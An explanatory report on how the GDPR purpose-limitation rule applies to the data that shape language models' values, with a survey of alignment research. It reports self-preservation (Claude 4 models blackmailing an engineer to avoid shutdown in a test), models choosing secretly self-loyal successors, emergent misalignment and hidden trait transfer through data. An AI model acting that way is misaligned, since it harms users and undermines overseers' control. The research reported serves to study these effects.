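# Purpose limitation and the data that shapes an AI model's values and behavior

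## Background: the purpose limitation rule and the stages of training

Purpose limitation is a rule of data protection law. An organization that collects personal data must say what it wants the data for, and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with that purpose. The rule dates from the era of mainframes and filing cabinets, but it now also applies to companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model's dispositions are its stable tendencies in what it says and does, including what it treats as good, bad or off limits. They come largely from its training data. Much of that data is text people wrote about themselves and each other for reasons unrelated to AI. This raises the question of whether a law about the use of personal data also limits how a developer can make a model behave.

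Nobody drafted the rule with that question in mind.

### From record-keeping to the GDPR

In 1972, a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) began to study how computers were changing the records that organizations keep on people. Its members included Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA, an early chatbot. Most members said they started without any sense of urgency but changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. The committee's 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed a code of "fair information practice" based on five principles. One principle, an early and strict form of purpose limitation, required that people have a way to stop information obtained for one purpose from being used for any other without their consent.

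According to Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, the US Congress applied these principles in earnest only to the federal government and to credit reporting, while European lawmakers extended them to nearly all handling of personal information by businesses and the state. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, passed resolutions on data banks in the private sector in 1973 and in the public sector in 1974. The 1973 resolution barred using data for other purposes without "appropriate authorisation".

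The test became looser in 1980, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted privacy guidelines. Under its *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980), an organization should specify its purposes no later than the moment of collection. It may then use the data for those purposes or for others "not incompatible" with them, and any other use needs consent or the authority of law. The HEW committee would have required consent for every new purpose, whereas the OECD's wording allows one without consent if it is close enough to the original. Much of the later argument is about how close it must be, which is the subject of the compatibility test now in Article 6(4) of the GDPR.

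The OECD's guidelines are not binding, but a treaty followed within months. The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing*, known as Convention 108, opened for signature in January 1981. Article 5 requires that personal data be "stored for specified and legitimate purposes" and not used in ways incompatible with them. In 1995 the European Union wrote the rule into its Data Protection Directive with two changes. The purposes also had to be explicit, and the requirement to have them applied to collecting data, whereas the convention's applied to storing it.

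The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in 2000 and binding since 2009, gave part of the rule constitutional rank. Under Article 8(2), organizations must process personal data "fairly for specified purposes" and with consent or another legitimate basis in law. The Charter does not explicitly mention incompatible reuse. Ordinary legislation covers that, and since May 2018 the legislation has been the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 5(1)(b) keeps the Directive's wording almost unchanged. An organization must have "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes when it collects data, and any later use must be compatible with them. The same provision treats archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, and statistics as compatible, subject to safeguards. Critics had urged the EU to drop the principle as unworkable for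 "big data". Hoofnagle and colleagues describe its survival as a political choice in favor of privacy.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since edited this sentence. The current text, *Principles relating to processing of personal data*, requires compatibility with the purposes for which "the controller" collected the data, "whether from the data subject or otherwise". This matters for a company that copies posts from someone else's website, because the purpose that counts is then the company's own, not the poster's or the website's.

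### The harm in view

The HEW committee feared that agencies would compile dossiers on people. An agency could use the Social Security number as a common key to combine information about a person from many unconnected systems, each of which had a good reason to hold its own part. People were losing control over records that could increasingly affect them.

Forty years later, the Article 29 Working Party, then an advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, used the term "mission creep" for this worry that people will find new uses for data because the data are already there. Its *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013) notes that people who share data usually have some idea of what the recipient will do with them, and it values honoring that expectation for the sake of trust and predictability. The Working Party also saw value in reuse, which is why the rule leaves room for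 it.

The rule covers ordinary facts as well as intimate ones. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981) explains why: the risk of harm generally depends on the context in which someone uses data, not on their content. For example, a home address that a delivery driver uses harmlessly is dangerous if a stalker has it. The report's examples of the interests at stake include employment and consumer credit. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later built a theory of privacy, contextual integrity, on a similar idea.

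These harms fall on the person whose data is on file, and they are caused by someone who looks that person up. Training a language model doesn't fit this pattern well. A developer who trains on a million forum posts typically makes no decision about any of the people who wrote them, and may never read any of the posts. The posts are certainly being used beyond their original purpose, but the effect appears mainly in how the model behaves toward everyone else.

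### The vocabulary

Personal data, under the GDPR, are any information about a human being whom someone has identified or could identify. Hoofnagle and colleagues stress that this can include public and trivial information, as well as a pseudonym or an IP address. The GDPR does not protect data about the dead.

Processing is almost anything done with personal data, including collecting, storing, disclosing and erasing it. Downloading a web page with someone's name on it is processing, and so is running that page through a training program.

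The controller is whoever decides why and how the processing happens, and is responsible for it. When a cloud provider runs the computers on a developer's instructions, the developer is the controller and the cloud provider is only a "processor".

Every act of processing also needs a legal basis under Article 6. The six bases are, roughly, consent, a contract with the person, a legal duty, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and the "legitimate interests" of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests override them. Hoofnagle and colleagues give the example of a pizzeria, which can give a customer's address to the driver because the contract requires it, and can probably mail the customer a new menu based on its legitimate interests. A controller must satisfy purpose limitation as well as having a legal basis, and the Working Party held that a controller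 cannot make an incompatible use lawful by finding a new legal basis for it.

Special category data are data on health, political opinion, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and a few similar matters. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing them unless one of its listed exceptions applies. Health has long been interpreted broadly, and the drafters of Convention 108 already took it to include past, present and future mental health.

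### How a model learns, and where people's data come in

Developers train a language model in stages, and personal data enter each stage by a different door.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, commonly trillions of words and word fragments ("tokens"). The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. Suppose a post reads "I haven't told my employer". If the model gave "employer" a probability of 0.02 after the first four words, the penalty is about 3.9. If it gave 0.5, the penalty is about 0.7. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty slightly. Nobody tells the model what to think of the post, but it picks up grammar, facts, tone and attitudes together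 because all of them help with prediction.

Most of this text comes from web scraping, the automated copying of web pages in bulk. The copied pages include names, biographies, quarrels and confessions. *Caught in the web*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, says that scraping will "almost invariably" collect personal data. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Working Party, adopted draft guidance on the practice. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) describe scraping as large-scale processing that often happens without the knowledge of the people concerned. According to Revera's *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI* (2026), the guidance also applies to companies that acquire an existing dataset.

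A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning teaches it to do so, using a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. In the simplest form, the developer collects demonstrations, each pairing a request with a good answer, and trains the model on them with the same prediction exercise. Paid writers produce some of the demonstrations. The requests can come from real users' conversations, which are full of personal detail, often about people other than the user.

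Training on human ratings is another kind of fine-tuning. People compare two answers or click a thumbs up or down, and the developer commonly uses these ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores answers. In the standard version for comparisons, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. The developer then adjusts the main model to produce answers that score higher. The personal data here include the rating itself, because a thumbs up attached to an account records which answer a person liked, to what question, and on what day.

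In these later stages, developers train models on data from people, on text written by other models, and on tasks that software can grade, such as programming exercises. How strongly each kind of data affects a model's dispositions is an empirical question.

### Two cases

A woman writes on a support forum, which anyone can read without logging in, that she has been depressed since the winter and has not told the school where she teaches. She uses a pseudonym but mentions her town. A developer scrapes the forum and pretrains a model on it. The post is personal data if someone could work out who she is, which may not be hard given her town, her profession and a few years of other posts. It is also special category data, because it concerns her mental health. The developer is a controller she has never dealt with, so for the developer this is third-party data.

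A man asks a company's chatbot how to tell his brother that he cannot lend him money again. The chatbot drafts a kind but firm message, and he gives it a thumbs up. The company keeps the conversation and the rating and wants to fine-tune its next model on both. These are first-party data, which the company collected from its own user under terms it wrote. Hoofnagle and colleagues find that the GDPR generally favors such direct relationships over third-party ones. But the conversation also includes information about the brother, who has not agreed to any of this.

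### What the rule leaves out

Purpose limitation covers only personal data. It does not apply to a geometry textbook, the novels of Jane Austen or a dishwasher manual, so a developer could do much to make a model cruel by training it on fiction without engaging the rule. The definition of personal data is also under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing it as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments rejected that change in October 2026, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They do want the GDPR to state expressly that legitimate interests can support AI training, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report. None of these changes is law yet, and according to the same report, the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position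 in February 2027.

The rule also concerns why someone uses data, not what a model learns from the data. Two developers might scrape the woman's forum, both for the stated purpose of training a general-purpose language model, and one model might turn out patient with people in distress and the other brusque. Purpose limitation doesn't distinguish between these developers, because their stated purpose is the same.

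Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, call the purpose limitation rule "essentially procedural". They argue that "improving user experience" is too vague a purpose for a video service to state, but that the same service would very likely comply if it wrote that it provides personalized video recommendations. It could fix the problem by rewording its purpose, without changing how it processes data. They allow one exception, the requirement that a purpose be legitimate, which brings in other law such as the ban on discrimination. That requirement could apply to a developer who set out to build an unlawfully discriminatory model, but it would cover the developer's aim and not the trained model. They also think the ban on incompatible reuse is much stronger than the duty to state a purpose. For example, a shop that collected an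 address for billing cannot later use it to recommend products by location, however carefully it words its purposes.

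## How training data shapes what a model values and does

A law that limits the use of personal data can affect a model's values and behavior only to the extent that personal data help produce them. Researchers study how training data shape these traits by training otherwise identical models on different data and comparing how the models behave. Much of this work is about misalignment, a tendency to act against the interests or instructions of the people a model should serve, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Misalignment is convenient to study because it is fairly easy to spot, but similar experiments cover milder traits, such as a stance on immigration or a fondness for owls.

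### Pretraining on text about AI

Pretraining corpora contain a lot of writing about AI, including novels about murderous computers and papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether this writing makes models behave worse. The researchers pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on about 550 billion tokens each. One model got ordinary web text. Another got the same text with most of the material about AI filtered out; the filter flagged 9.3% of the main corpus. The other two got ordinary text plus synthetic documents (written by other models), which made up about 1% of the training data. These documents described an AI facing a high-stakes choice, which it made badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

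The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two options. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developer's specification or secretly loyal to the model itself. The model trained on ordinary text picked the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the filtered model picked it 31% of the time. Training on documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate to 51%, while training on documents about well-behaved AIs cut it to 9%. On questions from a textbook for which the researchers had generated no documents, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs picked the misaligned option 6% of the time, compared with 40% for the ordinary model.

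A pretrained model predicts how a text continues, so when the text presents it as an AI assistant, it draws on its training text about how AI assistants act. Tice and colleagues describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Even after both models had the same fine-tuning and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

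Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has reported a similar effect. In a test scenario, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on stories about admirable AIs and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind also survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. The paper proposes much the same mechanism, in which the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of AIs when safety training does not cover a situation.

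The main doubt is whether the effect extends beyond tests that resemble the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained copies of a model similar to the company's o4-mini on 230,000 documents from one or the other of Tice and colleagues' two sets, then trained them to reason about mathematics and code. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models ranked as expected. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs mostly scored about the same. On tasks where the model acts on its own, neither differed significantly on average from a model trained on neither set. The researchers caution that their roughly 340 million tokens may have been too few.

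In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model of roughly 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a fictional trading company whose dispatchers follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples replaced by ones that chose profit over the charter, and the figure dropped to 13%. Yet in conversation this second model endorsed the charter about as often as the first, which suggests that asking a model about its values is a poor way to find out how it will act.

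### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behavior can also cause bad behavior in unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a bored user try expired medicines. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

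In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a class. The content of the code therefore cannot be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the training examples imply, because someone who hands over dangerous code without saying so is probably malicious in other ways too.

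Later work found patterns of activity inside models that fit this account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified one in GPT-4o that pushes the model toward misalignment when researchers strengthen it. The pretraining documents that activate it most are quotations from morally questionable characters. On this view, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, and fine-tuning on insecure code determines which kind it imitates. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested the idea on a 14-billion-parameter model. Blocking a similar set of patterns during fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding the patterns to a model that had received no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

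The explanation is not settled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) points out that the rival accounts rest on different models and datasets, so nobody can yet test them against each other. Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models and attributes it largely to training for too long. In most cases, stopping earlier avoided it and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Betley and colleagues were less hopeful about early stopping, based on their runs with a different model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced the effect in all four of the fairly small models they tried, at rates of 17% to 35%, using subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. The effect is real, but it depends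 considerably on the model, the dataset and the length of training.

### Subliminal learning

In both of those lines of research, a person reading the training data could at least guess what it might teach. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a reader cannot always do this. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then discarded anything that was not a plain list and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

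Misalignment can also pass from teacher to student in this way. When the teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, a student trained on its numbers gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They also trained a student on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems, after filtering out any sign of misalignment. That student gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for controls.

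Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They assume that the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and that a small training step toward some trait moves the teacher's parameters by a vector d. If the student then takes a small step toward imitating the teacher's output on any input, its parameters move by a vector e with e · d ≥ 0. This means the student almost always moves toward the trait and never away from it. The argument depends on the shared starting point, and in the main experiments traits generally passed only between models that had one.

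Some researchers doubt how general this is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Researchers also dispute whether the models need a shared starting point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that three animal preferences did not transfer between models from different families, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between small models with different starting points and different pretraining data.

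A related technique matters more for personal data because it works on text that already exists. A developer starts with a large set of preference pairs, each with a request, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A model scores each pair by how much more it favors the preferred answer when given an instruction such as "You really love owls" than when not. The developer keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains on them without the instruction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs this way, and training on them made several models more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) or more misaligned. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applied the same selection to collections that include answers people had posted on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. This suggests that training on the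 right subset of ordinary human writing can give a model a trait that none of the writers expressed.

### The stage at which values are set

Which step of fine-tuning fixes a disposition matters legally, because different steps use data from different sources. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters during fine-tuning, regularly asking them 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

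Most of the change in the models' values came from training on demonstrations, and it happened early in that step. When one model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, it barely became more neutral but became more supportive of immigration. Later training on standard sets of human preferences changed the models' values much less. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in those sets tend to express nearly the same values, so a model learns little about values from comparing them. When they built a dataset in which the two answers did differ in values, preference training could shift the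 model's values.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how firmly models hold such values. They took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of the two groups' answers, with one group's share ranging from 0% to 100%. The models exaggerated any imbalance in the mixture, though less so when they reasoned before answering. Their answers also shifted, but more weakly, on questions outside the training data.

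Whether a balanced mixture of data undid the lean depended on the training method. A second round of training on balanced demonstrations brought a model back to the middle wherever it had started. A balanced round of training on comparisons changed it little, and correcting a strong lean took a clear majority of answers from the other side. For some models, no mixture corrected the lean if the later training included reinforcement learning.

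These two studies measured what models say, which Baines and colleagues found can differ from what they do, and Bhatia and colleagues deliberately excluded pretraining. Some evidence suggests that pretraining still matters after narrow fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the harmful training began to partly predict how misaligned its answers would become. The most plausible reading is that pretraining supplies the range of characters a model can play and a default among them, while demonstrations determine which one it usually plays.

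### How much data it takes

Shifting a model's behavior through pretraining takes a small share of the data but a large absolute amount. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion tokens of helpful documents. Adding only 500 million tokens at the very end, roughly 0.1% of all the model's training data, worked nearly as well. After fine-tuning, that model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout.

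Fine-tuning can work with very little data, as the 164 examples in the trading experiment show. The quality of the data matters more than its volume. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 30 million tokens of examples in which it declined to misbehave, and misalignment in their tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples reduced it to about 1%. They got the same improvement from 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma.

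Which examples a developer uses also matters. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that training on one 5% of a harmful dataset produced misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another 5% produced only 20%. The effect also depends on the rest of the training data. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment in which at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure code before misalignment spread, far more than the 2% that overturned the charter. This is probably because the other 98% of the trading examples were neutral between the two motives, whereas the good code in the coding experiment counteracted the insecure code.

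None of these studies measured the effect of removing one person's writing from pretraining, but it must be tiny. If the teacher's post about her depression is 200 tokens long, it is less than a billionth of a 500-billion-token corpus. Her objection could matter a great deal to her without making any detectable difference to the model's character. Removing a whole category of text can change its behavior. Tice and colleagues cut misaligned choices by 14 points when they removed most writing about AI. A legal limit on pretraining data would have to work at that scale to change a model's dispositions. In fine-tuning, a rule on whether a company may use a few thousand conversations could be enough.

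### Whether the decisive data are personal data

Most of these experiments did not train on personal data. Models wrote the stories about AI, and the insecure code and the lists of numbers were also synthetic. The survey answers in Liu and colleagues' work describe the majority view of a group and do not identify anyone. The training needed only the totals, not the individual responses behind them, which are more sensitive because they record people's politics and religion. Those responses would be special category data for anyone who could link them to a respondent.

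The use of synthetic data in these experiments probably reflects how researchers work as well as how models learn. Synthetic data are cheap and easy to control, and a researcher who wants 6,000 examples of one fault will rarely find them ready-made. So the experiments show that a developer can shape a model without personal data, but not that personal data have no influence on the models people use.

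Vetter and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the patterns behind misalignment. Many were about fictional villains, but others were political blog posts and first-person accounts of abuse, which are highly personal. The researchers then fine-tuned models on these documents, lightly edited and paired with suitable requests. This did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers about a third of the time. Fine-tuning on 1,000 new questions and answers that a model wrote from the same documents raised misalignment to as much as 10.8%, with far less incoherence.

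Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role, and that synthetic examples do this efficiently because they look like an assistant's answers. They can't tell whether the format or the model's phrasing is responsible. Fine-tuning on human-written text can also be harmful. Betley and colleagues mention an experiment in which incorrect human answers caused broad misalignment, though again mixed with incoherence.

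The WildChat dataset consists of real people's conversations, much of it presumably personal data. But Bhatia and colleagues think the neutral tone of models trained on it came from the replies, which were written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model known for declining to take sides. A dataset full of personal data can still pass on a disposition mainly through the part its users did not write. User ratings connect personal data to behavior more directly, since they can reward a model for flattering people.

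Most of the human writing is in the pretraining data, but none of these studies pretrained a model with personal data removed, so the effect on its dispositions is unknown. The effect on villainy might be small, because the data would still include fiction, which is full of villains. The effect on how a model responds to someone who is depressed could be larger. People describe being depressed to each other on forums in a volume and variety that novels and medical textbooks don't match, and a developer would need to find or write a substitute.

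### Whether removing names would change the effect

Removing names from training data probably doesn't stop a model from learning most dispositions. Liu and colleagues' models adopted a group's politics from answers with no names attached. Cloud and colleagues reduced the training data to bare numbers, and the trait still transferred. Those numbers came from another model, usually a closely related one, so the result doesn't prove anything about human posts. It does show that removing visible references to a trait doesn't guarantee that the trait is gone.

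The way pretraining works supports the same conclusion. The sentence "I haven't told my employer" contains no identifier, and a model learns much the same thing from predicting its last word whether or not a username appears above the post. If a developer deleted the teacher's pseudonym and town, nearly everything that could affect how the model treats depressed people would remain: her tone, her fears, and other members' replies. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared a model trained on identifiable text with one trained on the same text with the identifiers removed.

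A name affects a model's behavior when the model associates a disposition with it. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved considerably more in a test scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Deleting real people's names from training data should likewise change what a model says about those people, and could weaken any trait the model has learned to associate with a famous person.

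Removing identifiers can protect the person in the data without much changing the model's dispositions. It can also take a post outside purpose limitation, but only if nobody can work out who wrote it. Deleting the teacher's pseudonym would not ensure that.

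## Stating a purpose, and reusing data collected for another

If a developer's training data still count as personal data, purpose limitation requires the developer to specify a purpose and bans reuse incompatible with the purpose the data were collected for. The Article 29 Working Party treated specifying a purpose as a precondition for most other data protection rules. Until a company says what its data are for, nobody can judge whether they are relevant or excessive, or when the company should delete them.

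### How specific the purpose must be

In a 2013 opinion, the Working Party advised companies to break general purposes into "sub-purposes" and avoid generic labels such as "marketing" and "further research", according to a law firm's summary, WSGR Data Advisor's *European Regulators Opine on Purpose Limitation Principle* (2013). Sweden's regulator, IMY, likewise warns that "to improve users' experience" is normally not enough as a stated purpose.

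It can be hard to predict how much detail a stated purpose needs. Data Protector (2013), a British blog, complained that the examples in the Working Party's opinion were inconsistent. The Working Party found a bank's aim of preventing "fraud and abuse of the financial system" too vague, but raised no such concern about an energy company that searched smart-meter data for fraud. The complaint seems fair. But if the bank's purpose is too vague, "training a general-purpose model" seems likely to be too vague as well, since such a model might be used for tasks as different as drafting a contract and discussing a bereavement.

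The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addressed this problem in a February 2024 consultation paper, *Generative AI second call for evidence*. It warned that developers who rely on very broad purposes, such as "processing data for the purpose of developing a generative AI model", will probably struggle to explain what processing the purpose covers, and therefore to show why they need a particular kind of personal data or why their interests outweigh those of the people concerned. The ICO did not call such a purpose unlawful. It accepted that developers can define early stages less precisely than later ones, and asked them to consider what kinds of deployment a model could lead to and what it will be able to do.

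The ICO also treated developing a model and developing an application based on it as separate purposes, whether or not the application involves fine-tuning. Building a store of scraped web pages can be a further purpose. A developer that does all three has to document each purpose and justify the personal data it uses for each.

That December, the ICO (2024) reported responses from 46 organizations on this topic. Sixteen had used its survey form, and 12 of those (75%) agreed with its analysis overall. The respondents were a small, self-selected group, and the creative industries, which are in dispute with AI developers, sent more responses than any other sector.

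Developers and some law firms objected that the uses of a general-purpose model are too open-ended for anyone to be explicit about them during development. Some civil society groups agreed that defining a specific purpose at that stage would be impossible, but this made them doubt the training rather than the rule. Financial companies that build on other firms' models worried that a purpose fixed by the developer would restrict what they could use a model for. Technology trade bodies added that development and deployment run in a cycle, because some models keep learning from use. The ICO kept its position. Respondents of all kinds had asked for examples of a sufficiently specific purpose, and the ICO said it would consider including some in future guidance.

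The ICO asks developers for much less than a prediction of every application, so their objection is weak. Before a company spends heavily on training a model, it knows whether it is building a chatbot or an image generator, and roughly who will pay for it.

In paragraph 64 of its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), written at the request of the Irish regulator, the EDPB says authorities should expect "a certain degree of detail" about the purpose of each stage of development. That may include the type of model, its expected functions, whether the developer means to sell it or keep it for internal use, and whether the aim is mainly research or commerce. Even if the developer does not yet know how it will deploy the model, some of the context should already be clear. A purpose stated as "AI development" would fail these criteria, while "training a language model that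 converses, writes and programs, for sale to businesses and the public" would probably pass. Slaughter and May note that the EDPB's 2026 draft on scraping also accepts that a developer may not yet have decided on an end use.

The longer statement covers every page of the public web, as the shorter one does. Specifying a purpose removes data from a training set only when combined with data minimization, the rule that a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. If a model is meant to discuss everything, a developer will find it as hard to show that it needs a given page as a regulator will to show that it doesn't. The GDPR puts the burden of proof on the developer, so in principle this difficulty counts against the developer. In practice, a regulator would have to be willing to demand that justification for a corpus of trillions of tokens.

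### Whether shaping a model's values needs its own stated purpose

Suppose one developer collects conversations to make its model write better, and another collects them to make its model more patient with people in distress. The law might require the second developer to state that specific purpose, or it might treat both purposes as improving a model.

The best argument for a separate statement comes from paragraph 64. The EDPB accepts there that a developer may process personal data to avoid biases and errors if it has "clearly and specifically identified" this aim within its purpose and cannot achieve the aim with other data, including synthetic or anonymized data. Correcting a bias shapes a model's dispositions. For example, a developer that trains a model to stop assuming that nurses are women is changing what the model treats as normal. If the developer has to identify that aim specifically,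 it is hard to see why it could leave out the aim of making the model neutral on immigration.

A separate statement of purpose would also make the minimization rule easier to apply. If a developer says only that it wants to "improve our models", a regulator has little basis for asking whether the developer needs real people's conversations. If the developer says it wants to make a model less likely to deceive its users, the regulator can point out that Tice and colleagues substantially changed a model's choices with synthetic documents, and ask why such documents would not be enough.

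The case against requiring developers to state value-shaping as a separate purpose is that a purpose is the reason for processing personal data, whereas a disposition is a feature of the resulting product. A carmaker that studies its customers' driving records to design a new car does not have to declare whether it wants the car to be fast or safe. In pretraining, a model also picks up attitudes through the same prediction exercise that teaches it grammar, so there is no separate act of value-shaping that could have its own purpose. And a duty to state purposes cannot cover the many dispositions that developers never intended. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, for example, they did not intend it to recommend enslaving humanity, but it did.

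These objections are strong for pretraining and weaker for fine-tuning. Under paragraph 64, regulators should first identify the processing activity and then ask about its purpose. Pretraining on a web corpus is plausibly one activity, for which a description of the model's functions should be enough. Selecting a few thousand users' conversations to change how a model handles one subject looks like a separate activity with its own purpose. Most respondents to the ICO thought that fine-tuning was more likely to have an explicit and specific purpose. So the better view is that a developer who selects personal data for their effect on a model's values should say what effect it wants, although neither the ICO nor the EDPB has taken that position.

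The duty to specify a purpose would be easy to satisfy. "To make our assistant flatter users less" is specific enough, and so is "to make our assistant more sympathetic to the government's immigration policy". Unless some other law forbids the aim, a developer can choose whatever values it wants the assistant to have, as long as it is open about them.

### The compatibility test

The second half of the rule limits what else a company may do with data it holds for a stated purpose. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. The list derives from a 2013 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party. The Working Party urged legislators to delete a broad exception to the compatibility requirement from the draft GDPR and to write a set of factors into the law.

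Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a legal commentary, adds that the list is not exhaustive and that a company does not need the test if the person has consented to the new use or certain kinds of legislation provide for it.

The leading case concerns a test database, a more ordinary use of data than AI training. After a technical fault in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied about a third of its customer data into a separate database for testing. According to Lexxion, a legal publisher, an ethical hacker got into that database in September 2019 and told the company, which reported the breach. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi for breaking the rules on purpose limitation and on how long companies may keep data. Digi challenged the fine in court, and the Hungarian judges asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what purpose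 limitation required.

In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the CJEU held that a company may copy customer data into a new database to run tests and correct errors if that use is compatible with the purposes for which it collected the data. The Court looked for a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between the two purposes. It saw one here, because errors in the subscriber database could disrupt the service customers had paid for, but it left the final assessment to the Hungarian court. It also held that Digi could not keep the test database for longer than the tests required.

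In its ruling, the Court treated copying data into a second database as further processing, even though the data never left the company. A chatbot provider that copies stored conversations into a training set is in the same position. The Court also wanted the further processing to be linked to the service that customers receive. A general benefit to the business might not be enough.

### The five factors applied

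The rest of the test is easiest to see in the two opening cases, the teacher's forum post about her depression and the man's conversation about lending money to his brother. Whether a scraper has to apply the test at all is disputed, but we can assume for now that it does, and that it must compare its own purpose with the forum's.

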